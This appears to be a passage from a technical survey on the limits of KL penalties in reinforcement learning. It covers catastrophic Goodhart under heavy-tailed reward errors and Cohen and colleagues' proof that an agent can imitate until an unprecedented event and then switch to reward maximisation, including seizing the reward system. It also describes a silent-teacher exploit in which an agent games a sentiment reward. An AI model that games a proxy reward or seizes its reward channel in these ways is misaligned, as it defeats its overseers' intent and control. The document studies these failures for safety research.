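Suppose the reference policy's average reward is zero and we want to raise it by c. We pick a threshold t above c, raise the total probability of all answers that score above t to c/t, and lower the probability of all other answers to make room, keeping the relative odds within each group unchanged. The answers above the threshold then contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average, so for large t the average reward rises by at least about c.

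The KL of this change is the two-coin divergence with p = c/t and q = F(t). For large t, nearly all of it comes from one term:

(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / F(t) )

The KL divergence is less than c · ln(1/F(t)) / t. For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as the threshold t rises.

The table gives the KL in nats for c = 10 and three kinds of tail.

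| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Power law, t⁻² | Exponential, e⁻ᵗ | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

With the power law and t = 1,000, answers scoring above t go from one in a million to one in a hundred, at a KL of 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000,000 the KL is only 0.00015 nats, and the guaranteed gain is still about 10. The actual gain is about 20, because answers above t score 2t on average in this distribution. With an exponential tail the same gain always takes close to 10 nats, and with a bell curve it takes more as t rises.

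This is consistent with the earlier limits on the probability of a bad event. The new policy is the worst-case policy for the event "reward above t", and it reaches the limit exactly. A KL budget still limits how often that event happens, but it doesn't limit the average of a quantity that can be arbitrarily large.

At t = 1,000,000 the new policy gives an unusual answer only once in 100,000 times. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of any utility between 0 and 1 changes by less than one percentage point. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the true utility is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference policy's level as the KL tends to zero. "Catastrophic" therefore means that optimisation achieves nothing of value, which is not necessarily a disaster. It can be a disaster if the harm is heavy-tailed, because the same construction applied to losses instead of rewards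 gives a policy with a tiny KL and an arbitrarily large average loss.

A KL penalty has the same problem as a KL budget. For any fixed β, one can choose a larger c and then a threshold high enough to make the KL negligible, so the penalised objective has no maximum. The previous section's formula for the optimal policy also fails, because the constant Z is infinite.

### From rewards to language-model policies

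So far the construction changes a distribution of rewards, but a developer trains a policy that chooses tokens. Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to policies by assuming that each token leads to exactly one next state and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions fit language models.

The proof constructs a new distribution over texts by multiplying the probability of each text that scores above t by one constant and the probability of each other text by a second constant. Texts with the same reward keep their relative odds, so the remainder term in the chain rule is zero and the KL between the text distributions equals the KL between the reward distributions. Next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over texts, so some policy produces this one exactly.

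The resulting policy has the same small trajectory KL and the same high average reward. Measuring the KL between occupancy measures instead would not avoid the problem, because the weakness is in the KL itself.

### What light tails guarantee

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also shows that if the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the average utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β tends to zero. The formal statement leaves out the independence condition, but the paper's discussion makes clear that the result requires it.

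The reason is simple when both tails are as thin as a bell curve's. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the error factor does not affect the distribution of V, so utility is distributed exactly as if training had used the true reward. An exponential tail is light by the definition above but not thin enough for this argument, because no optimum exists when β is below a certain value.

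Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast when a developer discards every answer whose proxy reward is below a threshold. An answer can pass a very high threshold through a huge error, very high utility, or a moderate amount of both. If the error has a much heavier tail than the utility, almost every answer that passes does so through a huge error alone. Such answers have only ordinary utility, so the average utility of the surviving answers falls back to the reference level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough, that average grows without limit instead.

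They checked this with best-of-n sampling on artificial data, raising n from 1 to 65,536. In most cases, utility varied twice as much as error. With normally distributed error, utility rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed error, utility rose at first, then began to decline at an n of about 100 to 1,000. With error from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, utility never rose noticeably above zero.

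### Light-tailed errors that depend on quality

The assumption that errors are independent of utility is strong and probably fails in practice. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimisation even though open reward models appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because errors depend on utility. The features that earn an answer an undeservedly high reward may also make the answer worse.

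Even if the proxy's errors average zero at every level of utility, optimising it can fail to find the best answers. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility follows a bell curve and the proxy is exact except for answers with utility between −1 and 1, whose scores contain large normally distributed errors. When only answers above a high proxy score are kept, nearly all of them come from this mediocre group. Kwa and colleagues say that the average utility tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It tends to 1, because answers near the top of the group need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold. In either case, optimisation misses the answers with utility above 1.

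Recent reward models show a similar pattern. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six of them to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Best-of-n then improves at first, because the average matters most when n is small, and later gets worse, because the highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. If both groups follow bell curves, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

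n = exp( (μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2 · (σ_wrong − σ_correct)²) )

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong answers, and the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. The crossover is then at about 3,000 samples, or 7 nats of KL.

The KL penalty has the same problem. If half of the reference model's answers are correct, the optimal policy for these scores gives 71% correct answers at β = 0.56 and 50% at β = 0.28. At β = 0.1, about one answer in 74 million is correct. Every distribution in this example is a bell curve, so light tails in a reward model's scores do not show that optimising them is safe.

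### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 replies from the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random text were approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, but the evidence on whether they were heavy-tailed was ambiguous. Its scores for the Llama replies looked light-tailed. The replies are the more relevant test because nobody uses a random-token generator as a reference policy.

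Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof, because a heavy-tailed error could in principle cancel out a heavy-tailed utility. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely.

Evidence from newer reward models is similar:

- Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, scored 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a bell curve.
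- *BEACON* (2025) reports roughly normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, with a few unusually low ones.
- Aouad and colleagues examined 8,192 answers to each of four prompts with their gold reward model. The scores were not normally distributed, but in all four cases they were skewed towards low values, which is not the side that reward maximisation exploits.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports heavy tails for some prompts but uses the term differently. It scales rewards to between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum. Such a reward is bounded, so the vanishing-KL construction does not apply to it.

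Samples of this size reveal little about the extreme tail. If one reply in a million had an enormous score, a sample of 16,000 would contain no such reply 98% of the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly changes tokens to increase the score.

The best input it found scored only about 2 points above the average reply, and its log-probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340. A policy that used this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2 would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in average reward. With the same KL, a developer could instead keep only the best 1.6 in a million of Llama 2's ordinary replies. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would raise the average reward by more than four standard deviations.

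The search found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but the test was weak. It looked for high scores without requiring plausible text, so it could turn up gibberish, to which language models give an extremely low probability. A fluent exploit of the same length, 133 tokens, might have a log-probability of −133. Using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of only 1.3 nats.

Training can also find nonsense that scores far higher. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small model to attack a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with token sequences that didn't have to form meaningful text. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve. The targeted reward kept rising, while the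 score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. This shows that an optimiser can find extreme errors in a recent reward model. It doesn't establish the theorem's premise, which concerns the tail of scores under the reference policy, before any attack.

### Clipping the reward or replacing the KL

Clipping the reward at some maximum makes heavy tails impossible, but the maximum has to be low to help. In the power-law example, clipping at 1,000 would still allow a gain of 10 at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Even a low maximum does not solve the problem in the previous section, where a bounded mistaken bonus made a one-in-a-million failure common.

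Clipping can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Its true reward is profit, which is known to be heavy-tailed, and a clipped reward would give the agent no incentive to prevent a large loss from becoming ten times larger. Clipping loses less useful information for a chatbot whose reward is only a rough measure of quality.

Another remedy, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, is to replace the KL with the *Rényi divergence*. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average probability ratio over the new policy's answers. The KL instead averages the logarithm of the ratio, so a huge ratio in a few answers hardly affects it. In the power-law example, the order-2 divergence is 4.6 nats at both t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000.

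A limit on the Rényi divergence provably bounds the average reward for a family of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, but not power laws. For power laws, the order of the divergence has to match the tail. With a tail of t⁻¹·⁵, the order-2 divergence vanishes just as the KL does, and order 3 is needed.

Zhang and colleagues made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which preserves the ranking of answers. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. Part of this benefit may come from a stricter penalty, since Zhang and colleagues used the same β throughout and the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence.

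### Whether training finds such policies

The theorem proves that policies with a high proxy reward and a tiny KL exist, but training might never reach one. Reinforcement learning can only make an answer more common after sampling it, and with 500 answers per batch, a one-in-a-million answer appears about once in 2,000 batches. At t = 1,000,000, the necessary answers occur once in a trillion samples, so the policies with the smallest KL are also the hardest to find. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the KL would more likely grow together, in which case utility might grow too.

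They are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget, where improving the quality of answers and exploiting errors both use up the budget. Once a policy has found an exploit, it can increase its proxy reward by making the exploit more extreme, and it can give up improvements in quality to free some of the budget for this. They expect utility to end up close to the reference level, but they support this with an informal model, not a proof.

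An exploit is much easier to find if training can approach it gradually. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters using PPO. They treated an ordinary reward model as the true utility and formed the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to target a KL of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than usual. Later, its answers consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion.

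They designed the error to be easy to exploit, and they note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result. But the experiment shows that an adjustable KL penalty can fail in practice. A reward of a billion overwhelms the penalty unless β rises by a similar factor. The model also didn't need to find an extremely rare answer by chance, because each additional "the" increased its reward a little.

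## When the reference policy is itself a learned imitation

A KL term keeps an agent close to its reference policy, so how much safety it provides depends on what the reference policy does. For a language model, the reference is usually another network trained to predict what people write. A developer may trust those people, but the KL term measures distance from the network. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable agent can exploit the difference between the network and the people it imitates, even if the network imitates them as well as its data allow.

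Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) published a later version with the same title and central claims. Both versions describe all leading language models as tied to a predictive base policy by a KL term. This description was already too broad in 2025, when the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the KL penalty for some tasks.

### Three policies and three divergences

The *trusted policy* is the behaviour of the people who supplied the demonstrations. The designer only needs to trust them to avoid the outcomes she fears. The *imitator* is a model trained on a record of their actions, and it is the reference policy. The *agent* is the policy that reinforcement learning then produces.

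Training an imitator raises the probability it gives to a trusted policy's recorded actions. On average, the log-probability of those actions equals a constant minus KL(trusted‖imitator), so training makes this divergence small. The KL penalty or budget then keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small. But safety requires a small KL(agent‖trusted), which the other two don't guarantee because KL does not obey the triangle inequality.

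Suppose a mountain guide never steps on the edge of a cliff path. An imitator that has watched the guide for a while still assigns a 0.5% probability to stepping there, and the agent copies the imitator exactly.

| Divergence for one choice of step | Value | What keeps it small |
|---|---|---|
| KL(trusted‖imitator) | 0.005 nats | Training the imitator |
| KL(agent‖imitator) | 0 | The KL penalty or budget |
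| KL(agent‖trusted) | Infinite | Nothing |

Cohen and colleagues use this construction to prove that KL(agent‖trusted) can be infinite however small the other two divergences are.

The infinite divergence makes this agent look worse than it is, since it steps on the rim only once in 200 choices. The problem is more serious when an agent uses its KL budget, because with 1 nat per choice measured from the imitation, it can step on the rim 30% of the time. Even if the guide did so once in a million choices instead of never, that agent would be 3.6 nats from the guide.

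The two-coin inequality still holds if q is the imitator's probability of the bad event, not the trusted policy's. A good imitation limits the gap between the two probabilities. If KL(trusted‖imitator) is 0.01 nats for a whole trajectory, the imitator does something the trusted policy never does in at most 1.0% of trajectories, by the same bound that *THINKSAFE* uses. But an agent with a KL budget of 1 nat from the imitator could then do it in 36% of trajectories.

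Theorists sometimes assume that the imitator gives every action some minimum probability. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) makes this assumption to prove performance guarantees for reinforcement learning with a reference policy learned from demonstrations. Without it, the KL from the expert to the imitator could be arbitrarily large. The minimum helps the imitator learn, but it also lets the agent take actions the expert would never take.

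### Why a simple exploit costs few nats

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Bayes' rule. It has many hypotheses about the trusted policy, each a program that computes the probability of every action. The imitator gives each hypothesis a weight, raises the weights of those that predicted the recorded actions well, and predicts the next action using the weighted average of their probabilities.

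*Solomonoff induction* is the version that considers every possible program. Before seeing any data, it gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Ray Solomonoff developed it in the 1960s as a formal version of Occam's razor.

The theorem applies when an *unprecedented* event E happens, meaning one that has never occurred in the history so far. In one of the paper's examples, E is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. The proof shows that the imitator cannot rule out a sudden change of behaviour after E.

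1. Take any program that models the trusted policy and write an altered version. It behaves the same until E occurs, then searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds some target near the maximum, and follows that policy.
2. The altered program is longer by at most Δ bits. These bits describe the event, the reward function and a number that tells the search when to stop, and add a fixed amount of code for the search itself. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
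3. Until E occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Every program has an altered version, so when E occurs the altered versions together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. From then on they all predict the same reward-seeking policy π*.

The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions after E at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under π*. The log of the probability ratio is at most ln(2^Δ), and averaging it over the actions of π* gives

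KL(π* ‖ imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2 ≈ 0.69 · Δ nats

The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms, the resulting bound is still true but looser than the one the proof supports.

We saw earlier that a policy can make an event of probability q certain at a KL of ln(1/q). Here the event is the imitator switching to π*, and the theorem shows that q is at least 2^(−Δ), even if the people in the data would never follow π*.

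The same inequality explains why Bayesian imitators learn well. If the trusted policy is one of the imitator's hypotheses and has prior weight w, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least w times its probability under the trusted policy. KL(trusted‖imitator) is then at most ln(1/w), however long the imitator runs. A prior that gives some weight to every short program therefore lets the imitator learn any simple demonstrator quickly, but it also keeps the KL penalty small for any simple exploit.

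An agent can copy the imitator, which adds no KL divergence, until a simple unprecedented event occurs, and then use its whole KL budget on the exploit. Cohen and colleagues define the KL as the largest value over all possible observations. This is stricter than the trajectory average used so far, but the exploit still stays within the limit.

The theorem shows that some policy earns near-maximal reward while having only a small KL divergence from the reference policy. To conclude that this policy is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour, for example because the surest way to keep the reward high is to seize control of the system that issues it. They also assume that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy.

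The paper describes the fixed amount of code, Δ, as small, roughly a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, but gives no figure. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, and the theorem would not show that a budget of 20 nats is unsafe. But the budget covers the agent's whole lifetime, so an agent that averages 0.01 nats per token would use 693 nats in about 69,000 tokens.

### Why more data helps so slowly

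In a familiar situation, more data makes an imitator more confident. Suppose it has watched the guide choose the inner side n times out of n and uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the probability of a rim step as 1/(n + 2). After a million observations, a policy that makes a rim step certain would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator at that step. Ten times as much data would increase the divergence, but only by 2.3 nats.

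The bound for an unprecedented situation does not include the amount of data. More experience helps only because simple events stop being unprecedented once they have happened, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by asking readers to compare the simplest new thing that happened to them last month with the simplest new thing that happened in their second month of life.

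They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "the clock reaches step T", which is always unprecedented when it happens. Some very large numbers have short descriptions. A power of ten, for instance, can be described by its exponent. Going from a million steps of experience to a trillion doubles the exponent from 6 to 12, which takes about one more bit to write down, so this part of the safe KL budget rises by only about 0.7 nats.

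An agent that waits for the step count to reach the next power of ten might wait a long time. After a million steps, it would have to wait nine million more. Other simple events may happen sooner. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the agent writes the teacher's lines and Mixtral writes the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier, DistilBERT, scores how positive the reply's sentiment is, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as its reward. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens.

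Mixtral is also the reference policy. At first the experimenters subtracted a fixed KL penalty for each token, as language model developers commonly do, but they couldn't find a suitable size for it. Either the penalty became negligible once the agent discovered a rewarding strategy, or it was so large that the agent learned nothing.

They therefore built a network whose total KL divergence over an episode cannot exceed a set budget. At every token, the agent chooses how much of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixes the agent's preferred probabilities with Mixtral's in the proportion that gives that much KL divergence. They raised the budget gradually from zero to its full value during the first half of training. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

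With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student replied with nothing. An empty reply has neutral sentiment and earns a reward of 0.5. Silence uses so few tokens that a conversation has room for many of these rewards, and the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget trying to force silence and had moderate success.

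Most of both agents' KL divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contains several empty lines, Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing the pattern adds little divergence. Similarly, the reward-seeking policy in the proof diverges from its reference policy mainly when it makes the switch, and very little afterwards. No heavy tail is involved, since each reward lies between 0 and 1.

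Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on conversations of up to 512 tokens with the same total KL budget. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, even though the KL per token was now half as large, which might suggest behaviour closer to Mixtral's. The researchers advise developers to limit the total KL rather than the KL per token.

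GPT-3.5-turbo judged pairs of transcripts. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the first-named policy won, with a margin of error of up to about 5 points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model at the time, but these differences are too large to attribute to a poor judge, and a teacher who never speaks is clearly a bad teacher.

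It is harder to show that the agent moved further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the 10-nat agent is probably more than 10 nats from the real writers. This is plausible, but nobody counted the conversations. The inference also requires the agent to be silent in nearly every episode. If it were silent in only half, a rate of one in 22,000 among real conversations would guarantee a KL of only 4.3 nats. Guaranteeing more than 10 nats would then require silent teachers to be rarer than one in 1.9 billion conversations.

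The experiment doesn't test one step of the theory. In the theorem, the exploit is simple *because* it maximises reward, so a short program can describe it as "find whatever earns the most". Silence earns a high reward in this game, but it is simple because an empty line is about the simplest thing one can write. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can push a good predictor into a simple, unhuman pattern with a small KL penalty, but not that the penalty would also be small for a complicated strategy, such as taking control of the reward system.

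### Total variation is a worse constraint

Cohen and colleagues show that limiting the total variation distance from the reference, instead of the KL divergence, would be worse, even if the reference were a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

The best policy under a limit on total variation (TV) distance from the reference policy raises the probability of an action only if that action is optimal for the reward. If it raised the probability of any other action, moving a little of the added probability to an optimal action would increase the expected reward without increasing the TV distance, so the policy could not have been the best one. If the optimal actions are exactly the ones the designer fears, the policy raises the probability only of dangerous actions.

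TV also penalizes a given increase in an outcome's probability equally, whether the reference produces that outcome every day or never. KL penalizes the increase much more when the outcome is rare. Suppose a designer wants to allow a change as large as the one between the two agents in the original cliff example. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, a TV limit of 0.386 would allow it in up to 38.6% of walks, while a KL limit of 0.434 nats would allow it in up to 4.5%.

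A very small total variation (TV) budget would still be safe, but a budget of 0.001 would also prevent the agent from improving more than 0.1% of its behaviour.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL term but replacing the imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). That imitator underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking the demonstrator for help.

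This imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps a *top set*. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all hypotheses ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses. The imitator then assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis in the top set.

Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses about the mountain guide remain in the top set, and they assign probabilities of 0, 1% and 5% to a step on the rim. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them and steps on the rim 2% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never steps on the rim, steps on the inner side 95% of the time, and asks the guide what to do the remaining 5% of the time.

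As long as the trusted policy itself is in the top set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted policy does. A smaller probability in the denominator makes the log-ratio larger, so for every agent

KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ trusted)

Any agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within b nats of the trusted policy. This guarantee, which ordinary imitation lacks, lets the designer use the trusted policy's own q. An agent with a finite KL cannot take an action that the trusted policy never takes. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

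The trusted policy might drop out of the top set if its actions happen to look untypical. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the guarantee fails with probability at most 0.1%. That bound is a thousand times the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster. To match that probability, the designer would need an α of one in a trillion.

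A smaller α keeps more hypotheses in the top set, so their predictions differ more often and the imitator asks for help more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time is finite. The probability of a query therefore tends to zero, but the number of queries can still grow without limit. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the demonstrator would have answered about 2,000 queries after a million steps. The bound on the expected sum grows in proportion to 1/α³, so reducing α from one in a billion to one in a trillion raises the bound a billionfold.

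In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than this limit suggests. It took over from a travel agent who passes on the restaurant preferences of three fussy clients, and it started with 531,441 hypotheses about her choices. If the hypotheses all start with equal weight, the proven limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 32,768 time steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, but none did in any of 20 runs.

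Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove an upper bound on how likely a bad event is when the imitator acts without further reinforcement learning. The bound tends to zero very slowly as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator. For the travel agent, it would be informative only for events with a probability below roughly e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The comparison of KL divergences above does not depend on this bound.

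Nobody knows how to build the pessimistic imitator for a realistic task, because it has to track the weights of an enormous number of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the top set, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. If all the models make the same error, the lowest of their probabilities can still be too high. The trusted policy must also be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is unrealistic in many settings. To choose α, the designer also has to estimate the weight of a policy she doesn't know.

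Bengio et al. (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar idea to reject dangerous actions directly. They search the Bayesian posterior for cautious and plausible hypotheses, and use these to bound the risk of harm. They, too, leave open how to turn the theory into a practical safeguard.

Even with a perfect version, an agent that must stay close to human behaviour may be unable to do much better than humans. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something the demonstrator couldn't. Another replied that if we can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, we can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A third thought that rewards extrapolate further, because one can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if it took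 steps no human would have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this limitation. They aim for an agent that is "decently-superhuman" and avoids catastrophe, and they offer no way to reach the best possible performance.

Another suggestion in the discussion was to check that an agent's output looks normal at every scale, from single tokens to high-level summaries. By the data-processing inequality, a KL budget already limits how far each summary's distribution can diverge, but only relative to the imitator's. If the imitator assigns a reasonable probability to a teacher being silent, checking the summaries won't reveal the problem.

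### How much an ideal imitator says about real ones

Solomonoff induction cannot run on any computer, since it would have to know the output of every program. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that because Solomonoff induction is extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, its failure is a warning about real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. They also cite the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

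Researchers dispute how far this resemblance goes. AIXI Labs, a research organisation, wants to extend safety guarantees like Cohen's to agents built on language models. Its founders believe that as agents with long horizons grow more powerful, they come to resemble some version of AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises reward and uses Solomonoff induction to predict the world. They say that this claim needs more rigour. A critic who replied to their announcement saw little reason to expect this from the way developers train AI. The critic argued that developers use short episodes and fairly secure rewards because these teach the behaviour they want, and will keep using them for that reason. An agent trained in this way gains nothing by waiting for an unprecedented event that comes after the episode has ended.

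*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay that defends the use of ideal models like AIXI, concedes that statements about AIXI hold for real systems only in the limit, at best. When a bound contains an unknown constant, a guarantee or warning that holds in the limit may have no bearing on a budget of 20 nats.

However, the proof works for any imitator that predicts with a weighted average of rules, not just full Solomonoff induction, as long as the rule "imitate until E, then maximise reward" has a weight that isn't tiny. A neural network has no explicit list of rules, but developers can measure how often it produces a behaviour in a new situation, and that frequency determines how many nats an agent needs to make the behaviour certain. For Mixtral and the silent teacher, 20 nats was enough. Developers could use methods for estimating rare events to make the same measurement for any other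 behaviour they can describe and safely provoke.

The remedy depends much more heavily on the ideal model. A single exploit that stays within a KL budget is enough to show that the budget fails for a given network. To show that a pessimistic imitator is safe, a developer would have to establish that it never overestimates any dangerous action in any situation, including ones that have not yet arisen, and no finite set of tests can establish that.

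## Penalising changed actions or changed states

Even with a trustworthy reference policy, the designer must decide which aspect of behaviour to compare. Most penalties compare action probabilities. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for comparing the states the agent visits instead. Its example is a self-driving car on a coastal road beside a cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road, while the training reward favours arriving quickly. A slightly higher chance of turning sharply towards the edge barely changes the car's action probabilities but greatly changes where the car ends up.

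Suppose a drive consists of 1,000 steering choices. At each one, the safe car turns over the cliff with probability one in a billion, so it goes over in about one drive in a million. Training raises this probability to one in a thousand per choice. The action KL at each choice is only 0.013 nats, about what TRPO allows in a single update, yet the trained car goes over the cliff in 63% of drives.

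This is consistent with the chain rule. The new car makes 632 choices per drive on average, so its trajectory KL is 8.1 nats, almost exactly the minimum that the two-coin inequality requires for such an increase. The total is large enough to be a clear warning, but averaged over the 1,000 steps it is 0.008 nats, which looks harmless. Laidlaw and colleagues analyse a discounted average of this kind and prove that, for any limit on it, however small, there are environments where a policy within the limit loses almost all of the possible return, while every optimal policy is very far from the reference.

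The designer could limit the total divergence instead, but that also rules out harmless changes. To guarantee that at most 1% of drives end over the cliff, she must set the limit at 0.082 nats per drive. Suppose the car also chooses 1,000 times per drive between two braking techniques that slow it equally well, and the safe car uses the first technique 90% of the time. A new policy that uses each technique half the time adds 511 nats, over 6,000 times the limit, even though the car follows exactly the same path as before.

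### Comparing occupancy measures

The new car spends 37% of its time at the foot of the cliff, while the safe car spends one two-millionth of its time there. The KL between their state occupancies is 4.7 nats, nearly 600 times the average action KL. The change of braking technique does not add to this state KL.

A designer could also compare occupancies of state-action pairs. By the chain rule, the KL between these equals the KL between the state occupancies plus the average action KL. A penalty on state-action pairs therefore penalises harmless changes in action at least as much as an equally weighted penalty on average action KL. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend trying both kinds of occupancy, and expect the state-only version to suit rewards that depend only on the state.

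For language models, penalising changed actions is mostly equivalent to penalising changed states. If we treat a whole reply as one action, the prompts are the only states, and training doesn't affect which prompts arrive. If we treat each token as an action, only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the token KLs. Laidlaw and colleagues give this as the reason action penalties have worked reasonably well for language models. Few other environments meet the conditions, which require every action to have a single certain result and every state to be reachable by only one route.

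### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

A designer chooses a proxy reward because, in ordinary behaviour, it tends to be high when the true reward is high. In traffic, for instance, fast cars usually mean short journeys. *Correlated Proxies*, the later version of the paper, defines a proxy as *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. In the paper's definition, *reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

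The accompanying guarantee uses the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ²(P‖Q) = Σₓ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

The χ² divergence of P from Q equals the average of P(x)/Q(x) over outcomes drawn from P, minus 1. The order-2 Rényi divergence is ln(1 + χ²), so χ² is just as sensitive to a few enormous ratios.

Let Z be the true reward and Z̃ the proxy reward, each standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Let r be their correlation under that policy.

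1. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for is Z̃ − rZ. Under the reference policy its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. Its mean under the new policy is therefore the sum of (Z̃ − rZ) times the change in occupancy, over all state-action pairs.
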